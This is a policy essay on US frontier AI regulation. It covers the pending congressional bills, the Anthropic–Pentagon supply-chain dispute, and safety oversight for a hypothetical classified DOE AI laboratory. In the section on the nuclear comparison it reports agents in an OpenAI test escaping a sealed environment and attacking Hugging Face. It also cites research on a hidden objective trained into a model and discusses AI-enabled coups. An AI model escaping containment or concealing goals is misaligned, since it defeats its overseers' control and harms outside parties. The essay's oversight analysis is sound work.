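Congress has three main proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. The most detailed public text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and report to the Commerce Department on the catastrophic risks of models they use internally. Any frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments by a licensed outside organisation.

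A sponsor quoted by Obernolte's office said the bill focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". The bill applies to an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its definitions do not specify whether a federal agency qualifies. DOE would probably escape the penalties of up to $1 million a day, because courts expect Congress to be explicit before anyone can fine the government, as DOE's case against Ohio showed.

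A company that runs a laboratory for DOE would have a weaker claim to be exempt. However, the main duties apply only to a developer that, with its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It is unclear from the definitions whether government-funded work counts. The computing threshold includes both the original training and later modifications, so a contractor that extensively retrained a company's model might qualify as a developer.

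Like California's law, the bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion could exempt a model that the government deliberately uses as a cyber weapon, but it is less clear that it would exempt an accident in which a laboratory lost control of a model. The bill also lets a developer delay publishing a report on a confidential national security deployment if it gives the report to the Commerce Department by the time the deployment begins.

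The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order (Trahan's office, 2026). If the developer were DOE, the Commerce Secretary would be giving orders to the Energy Secretary, and the order could be hard to enforce because the Justice Department holds that executive agencies cannot sue each other.

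Trahan has been reworking the bill, perhaps without Obernolte's support. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The other two proposals also focus on private developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A laboratory that kept its model on a classified network might never count as releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. A contractor might count as an AI company, but DOE would not. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department,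 outside DOE and the Pentagon. Congress could give that regulator authority over government laboratories by naming them in the legislation.

A separate House bill, the American AI Security Act, would require NSA reviews before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argued that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviewers. The same shortage would affect hiring civilian auditors for a weapons laboratory.

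Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for frontier AI legislation. Some Republicans may support them, but Trump has opposed measures that could hold the industry back, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

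### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where the law sets no limits, a company can try to set them through its contract. Anthropic's usage policy for military and intelligence customers ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* explains that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked for permission to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop its other restrictions but kept those two.

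On 27 February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for businesses with ties to foreign adversaries. He said military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, but he expected the company to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal letters that followed relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

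A senior Pentagon official told Gold that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses of an important tool. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* added that a supplier's power to withhold or change a technology is an operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. This is a serious concern, because nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander needs to know that a system will work in a war.

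Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for insisting on safety limits. It also argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by treating Claude as too dangerous for contractors to use while requiring six more months of its use, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that 17 former national security officials supported the company. They warned that no developer could promise to keep its products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a blacklisting.

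OpenAI announced its own classified deal with the Pentagon on the day of Hegseth's order. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to CNA's *How the Anthropic-Pentagon dispute over AI safeguards escalated*. If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon could accept limits on much the same subjects, and its dispute with Anthropic may have been as much about the wording of the limits and who would interpret them as about the uses themselves.

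The two courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic and called the record behind the government's actions "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She found that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). Her order blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, Popular AI, 2026).

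The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute. On 25 September it upheld that designation two to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk.

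Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The September ruling stands until the court agrees.

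DOE's contracts impose the customer's safety rules on the supplier. Anthropic, as a supplier, tried to impose its own terms on the Pentagon, which could reject them and look for another supplier. A supplier's contract limits can restrain a government that agrees to them, but they are weak protection against one that does not. They also do not cover a model that a government laboratory trains for itself.

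### The rules in December 2026

The table includes the congressional proposals for comparison, although they bind nobody yet.

| Rule | Who is bound | Exemption | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that provide or use AI in the EU | Exclusively military, defence or national security systems; some research | The European Commission and national authorities |
| California's frontier AI law, and New York's from January 2027 | Private frontier developers | Federal facilities, because Congress has not authorised state regulation | State authorities |
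| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Federal agencies that use or buy AI | National security systems; waivers by an agency's chief AI officer | The agencies, reporting to OMB |
| 2024 national security framework (standing uncertain) | Agencies that use AI in national security systems | Waivers by an agency's chief AI officer | The agencies |
| Directive 3000.09 | The Defense Department, for autonomous weapons | Cyber weapons and non-weapon systems; urgent waivers | Senior defence officials |
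| DOE safety regulations and orders | DOE and its contractors, for nuclear, radiation and workplace hazards | They do not address a model's behaviour | DOE |
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies must offer assessments; developers may take part | No developer has to submit a model | The NSA, for cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Everyone else, including government laboratories | Company teams, hired auditors and board committees |
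| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | Frontier developers in interstate or foreign commerce; federal bodies unclear | Risks from lawful federal activity | Auditors, licensed assessors and the Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Developers that release advanced models; government laboratories unclear | Possibly models that never leave a classified network | A regulator in the Commerce Department |
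| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | AI companies; government laboratories unclear | Not settled | A regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluators inside companies |
| Supplier's contract terms | A government customer that accepts them | The customer can refuse them or change supplier | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses the model |

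## Designing safety regulation for a government AI laboratory

An American government laboratory can train an advanced AI model in secret without showing anyone outside its department that the model is safe. Most proposals for changing this concern a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. That project would be much bigger than today's laboratories, but the proposals are a useful starting point because a smaller classified project would also need a safety standard, someone to check that it is met and a way to stop the work.

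### Proposals for a state-run project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The following April, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examined how such a project could work, drawing on interviews with more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese spies had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, so a national project would need tight security from the start.

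Harris and Harris wanted controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. They also wanted the project to weigh how well it could control its models against the need for speed when deciding what to build. If the project does this weighing itself, it has the same conflict of interest that led DOE to put weapons production ahead of safety.

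Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out a much more detailed safety plan. It has three priorities, although the abstract mentions four. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, keep the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the beginning for what happens if it succeeds. The plan has seven safety features:

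- Staff report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders and can dissent without fear of punishment.
- Any member of the technical staff can start an emergency pause, and work stops at fixed checkpoints until the project has shown that it is safe to continue.
- A civilian board of technical experts approves or forbids the main decisions, using powers from Congress.
- Internal auditors examine the safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
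- Another office tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises.
- A DOE laboratory develops ways to verify an international agreement limiting AI.
- The project limits how far AI systems can speed up or take over its own research.

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the work is secret but that board members can see as much of it as the on-site contractors can. Nearly everyone checking the work would be inside the government.

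A single project may never exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether the government would nationalise AI companies, start its own project or form a partnership, and lists how to manage central control as a research question. Some analysts instead expect "soft nationalisation", in which the government gradually gains control of private companies. They think a complete takeover is unlikely because the companies are so valuable and would fight it in court. As security worries grow, the government might require reports, then station officials inside the companies, then insist on approving large training runs. The work would become secret one contract at a time, and each agency would check compliance with the controls it had added.

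According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), senior Trump administration officials have reportedly already held early talks with AI companies about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. An ownership stake would not determine who regulates safety, and it would give the government a financial reason to regulate the company leniently.

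The research organisation Forethought worries most about the people in charge. Its *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that a small group controlling the only advanced AI project could use it to seize power, and therefore recommends several overseers, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds compulsory outside audits, oversight that works despite classification, and an expiry date for the project's authority. It also recommends drafting the plan now, because a government in a crisis tends to use whatever template is available.

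### A hypothetical project

Suppose DOE asks the contractor that runs one of its weapons laboratories to build a classified AI model for weapons design and cyber defence. The laboratory buys a copy of a private developer's model, trains it much further on secret data, and plans to let it write code for its successor. NNSA wants the model within two years because it believes a rival state is close behind. The contractor earns part of its fee by meeting the deadline.

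DOE now has to make the same choices for AI that it made for plutonium: which standard to use, how to make it binding, who checks compliance, what the inspectors can see, and who can stop the work.

### The standard

The quickest option is to adopt the developer's frontier safety framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities an AI company tests for and how it will respond to them. The laboratory could start at once, and outside evaluators would already know many of the tests. But Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that companies often defined their thresholds vaguely. Anthropic's framework also let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was getting ahead. A laboratory that believes it is in a race could use such a clause almost immediately.

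The framework also has the wrong purpose for this project. A company tests whether its model could help a customer build a weapon so that it can prevent such use, whereas the laboratory wants a model that helps its own staff build weapons. The laboratory would have to drop or rewrite some of the most important thresholds and add new ones for who can use the model and what it can control.

The other main option is to require a safety case before each major step. Hastings-Woodhouse would require one before the main training begins, after it ends, before staff use the model, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. A safety case can suit an unusual project better than a fixed list of tests, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead.

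However, a good safety case may be impossible to write. Hastings-Woodhouse judged in 2025 that nobody could yet produce a full one for models significantly more advanced than those then available, and concluded that pauses were likely. There is also no agreed level of acceptable risk. The NRC expects a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Suppose a board set a limit of 1 in 10,000 for losing control of a model, and one expert team estimated the risk at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. The board would stop the project if it accepted the first estimate and let it continue if it accepted the second, but it would have no established way to decide between them.

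DOE could combine the two options. The developer's framework, as it stood on a fixed date, would be the minimum wherever it fits. The laboratory would write safety cases for everything it changed, such as the weapons data, the new users and the plan to let the model write code. Each case would cover one use on one network, which is easier to argue about than whether a model is safe in general.

The standard is failing if the laboratory raises a threshold soon after its model crosses it, or reuses the developer's test results for a model it has since retrained. Another bad sign is a safety case that arrives after managers have announced the start date. The people who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft started out believing that it was safe, and a laboratory with a deadline may do the same with its model.

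### The instrument

| Instrument | Reason to use it | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental order | DOE can write it quickly and classify the details | Exemptions multiply, or Congress learns of changes only after they take effect |
| Contract | It binds the company and can tie its fee to safety | The company earns more by meeting the deadline than it loses by cutting corners |
| Regulation | Outsiders can comment, and DOE has to follow a public process to withdraw it | It leaves the important details to standards that DOE can rewrite alone |
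| Statute | Only Congress can repeal it, and it can create a checker outside DOE | Its definitions no longer cover the models that the laboratory trains |

*AI-Enabled Coups* points out that laws are hard to establish but also hard to remove, while internal policies are easy to establish and remove. DOE's directives since 2025 are a good example of how easily internal policies can be removed. The powers to inspect the project, forbid a step and stop the work are the most important, so they belong in a statute. A regulation can set the standard, and orders and contract terms can fill in the details.

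The regulation can be public even though the project is secret. Publishing a rule that the laboratory must write a safety case before giving a model new permissions reveals nothing about a warhead. The safety case itself would be classified.

Congress may take longer to pass a law than the laboratory takes to build its model. DOE could start with an order and a contract clause, but it would need to promise Congress advance notice of any change. Forethought notes that Congress must pass bills for the military and the intelligence agencies every year, and that adding a provision to one of these is easier than passing a separate law.

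The definitions in a statute can also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model. Winter and Bullock recommend letting a regulator update such definitions. For a government laboratory, the regulator would need to be outside DOE, or the department could change the definitions to exempt its own project.

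### The checker

An internal safety office would be the fastest choice because its staff would already have clearances, work near the project and understand its equipment. The Navy's reactor programme shows that an internal regulator can work well if it has expert staff and a leader with a long term. But the office's boss would also be subject to NNSA's deadline. The office is failing if its head reports to the project's manager, or if its objections become suggestions before they reach the Energy Secretary.

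An advisory board would be more independent, and leaving the final decision with DOE would avoid a dispute over who controls national defence. But the board would rely mainly on publicity to put pressure on DOE, and it could not publish much about a classified model. The board would be failing if DOE accepted every recommendation but kept postponing the work.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board that can forbid training a model at a new scale or using it in a new way. Passing each checkpoint would require a supermajority. The board would judge only technical safety and leave military strategy to others. This is the best option for the hypothetical project because the laboratory would need permission before each step. Like the CDC at Fort Detrick, the board could stop work without going to court.

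Hastings-Woodhouse would have members appointed in the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Vacancies have weakened that board. If a project needed a board's approval, however, vacancies would hold up the work, which would give the President a reason to fill the seats. The President might still choose people who would approve anything. Senate confirmation and a limit on how many members can come from one party would help, but neither guarantees independence.

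Qualified board members would also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. The people who know most about advanced models often work for companies that might supply the laboratory. The board would need rules on conflicts of interest and enough money to hire its own engineers.

An internal office would still do the daily checking. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one team to examine how the project manages risk and another to only estimate it. In a 1983 report, the National Research Council recommended keeping the two jobs distinct but warned that completely separating the staff could stop them from talking to each other. Weekly meetings might prevent this. The board is failing if it approves every request without conditions, or if it learns about a training run only after the laboratory has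 started it.

### Access for cleared evaluators

The laboratory could send the evaluators written reports, let them question the model, or give them the model together with its training data, records and staff. Reports protect the most secrets, but the evaluators would see only what the laboratory had chosen to test. Questioning the model is better, but evaluators can still miss a serious problem. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team that could only query the model did not find it, while teams with the training data did.

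The evaluators for this project would therefore need the fullest access, though not every evaluator would need every secret. A specialist in cyberattacks could test the model without seeing the warhead designs in its training data, which a colleague with a nuclear weapons clearance could examine. *AI-Enabled Coups* also calls for outside auditors to see enough to verify that any redactions are appropriate.

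The dispute over the Nevada site shows that a clearance does not guarantee access. Making a project's permission to proceed depend on the evaluators' access would discourage withholding information, because the board would not vote until the evaluators had seen what they asked for, and the project could not pass its next checkpoint without that vote. A cleared arbiter outside DOE would settle disputes and make sure that DOE did not delay the clearances.

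Staff are another source of information, and in secret work they may be the only one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like the NRC's, in which a three-person panel considers technical objections. A representative could present the objection so that the employee stays anonymous. Federal law already protects contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it can be hard to prove that an AI risk is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

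The model's original developer is a poor substitute for these evaluators because, as Forethought notes, government contracts often require the company to keep no data about how officials use its model. The evaluators' access is failing if they receive slides instead of results, if their clearances take longer than the training they are meant to examine, or if staff, before talking to them, ask whether a manager has to be present.

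### The power to stop

In June 2026 the US government shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over cybersecurity concerns. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) says that officials used export controls because these were the strongest tool they had at short notice, and that they did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Export controls would be little use against a model that DOE keeps on its own network, and the officials deciding whether to shut it down might be the ones who had asked for it.

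Hastings-Woodhouse would let even the most junior technical employee halt a training run by contacting one designated person. The employee would have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The board would make the final decision. The President could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Toyota similarly lets any worker on its production lines stop the line by pulling a cord.

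The main objection to letting staff halt work immediately is that a spy or disgruntled employee could keep stopping a project the country urgently needs. Hastings-Woodhouse considers having staff request a pause from internal reviewers, who must answer quickly. This protects better against sabotage but less well against a danger that develops within minutes. An hour-long false alarm would barely delay a two-year project, so the immediate halt seems the better choice as long as somebody senior has to approve anything longer.

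Urgent news also has to reach the right people. In 1959, the US government set up CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the President. In its first year, it cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities, with regular drills.

The board could refuse one permission without closing the project. It might let scientists keep using the model for calculations but not for writing its successor's code. If the President thought national defence required the work to continue, a provision like the one in the waste laws could allow the President, but not the laboratory, to grant a written exemption for a limited time, with a report to Congress.

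The power to stop work is failing if nobody ever uses it, even in drills, or if people who use it soon lose their jobs. Other signs of failure would be routine renewal of presidential exemptions, or a halted model that keeps running at another laboratory under a new name.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The two cases are most alike in their institutions. In both, the department sets the deadline, pays a contractor to meet it and decides whether the work is safe. Belief in an arms race also makes officials reluctant to let outsiders stop the work.

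Secrecy may hinder safety oversight even more at an AI laboratory than at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can publish a good deal about fire doors and sprinklers at Los Alamos without describing a warhead. But a safety report on an AI model describes what the model can do, which may be what the government wants to hide from a rival. Outsiders would see much less of the evidence, so a reviewer with a security clearance would matter more.

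The comparison is much weaker on measurement. Engineers argue about the leak path factor at PF-4, but they agree on what a rem is and roughly how to calculate a dose. AI has no equivalent unit for the chance that a model will escape its operators' control or help somebody misuse it. It also has nothing like a site boundary. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran AI agents in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The agents found a way onto the internet and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. Because this happened during testing, a regulator that waited until a model's release would have been too late.

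A model is also easier to copy than a reactor. A nuclear licence can cover a building because the plutonium stays there, but a licence for one computing centre would not control a copy of the model on a military network. The licence has to cover the model and its uses wherever they are. Copying does help the regulator in one way, because evaluators can test an identical copy while the laboratory keeps working, which is impossible with a plutonium plant.

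War on the Rocks contrasts the close custody of nuclear weapons with AI companies' need to distribute their products widely. In this respect the nuclear comparison fits a classified government laboratory better than it fits OpenAI, because the laboratory has no customers and can keep its model under guard.

Government scientists and their contractors built the first nuclear weapons before there was a civil nuclear industry, but in AI private companies are ahead. A government laboratory therefore has to buy or imitate their models, and both the laboratory and its regulator have to compete with them for staff. Competition among the companies helps the regulator by giving it other models to compare with the laboratory's and other experts to consult. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that if one national project got far ahead of everyone else, outside auditors might not understand it well enough to find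 a problem.

A promise to match civilian standards offers less protection in AI because civilian AI regulation is unfinished. A secret laboratory could meet the same standards as private companies and still have no outside body that could forbid a dangerous step, so its regulator would have to set some standards that companies do not yet face.

### Speed, secrecy and whether the laboratory should exist

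The risk of losing a lead to China is a serious argument against outside safety review. Harris and Harris believe that China is a real competitor and that whoever first builds and controls superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could gain a permanent advantage. If China's laboratories have no outside regulator, every month an American board spends reviewing a model could bring China a month closer to catching up. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made a similar argument about delay when it opposed licensing for weapons plants.

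Whether a country can accept the delay from safety reviews depends on how long the reviews take and how far ahead the country is. If the board took 30 days at each of four checkpoints, the reviews would add 120 days to the hypothetical two-year project. A country with a year's lead would still be ahead after that delay, but one with a three-month lead would lose it unless the evaluators did most of their testing while the work continued.

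Governments can also misjudge the race. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. This is a good reason to have someone outside the laboratory estimate the lead. Khlaaf (2025) goes further in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, arguing that AI companies and some safety organisations have used a supposed arms race to replace established safety methods with vaguer ones, which lowers the standard for military AI and harms national security. An unreliable model endangers the armed forces that depend on it, even if they get it before their rivals.

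Others think secrecy makes outside checks more necessary. Forethought points out that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to oversee military and intelligence work. Some protection now comes from officials and soldiers who refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. AI could replace many of these people, and perfect obedience would not make a model safer if its operators were abusing their power. This argument applies even to a laboratory with excellent safety engineering, whose models are unlikely to escape control.

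A third group doubts that the laboratory should exist. R Street Institute argues that government ownership would let officials pick winners and would stifle the competition that produces better technology. It prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate so much power, even though a single project might reduce reckless competition between companies. Checks inside the project would be a matter of policy, so its leaders could later abandon them.

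On the other side, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs should not control it. War on the Rocks points out that voters elect the President but not the heads of AI companies, though it does not call for nationalisation. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the case for a project led by a coalition of democracies, under a temporary arrangement, is stronger if the first AGI could lead to a world government. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches a design for such a project. The countries involved could check one another, but each would also have secrets to keep from its partners.

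The hypothetical laboratory would be one developer among many, so the case against a national monopoly does not settle what to do about it. Governments already have classified computers, weapons data and access to advanced models, so they could start such a project without nationalising the industry.

Winter and Bullock think it is too early for a strict licensing system for private AI companies, because regulators are bad at predicting technology. Their worry about holding back private innovation applies much less when the government is regulating itself. They also warn that it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to test models and share information. If Congress waits until the project has started, the only people qualified to inspect the model may be the ones building it. Congress could instead pay for evaluators with security clearances and settle their right of access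 before DOE chooses a laboratory.
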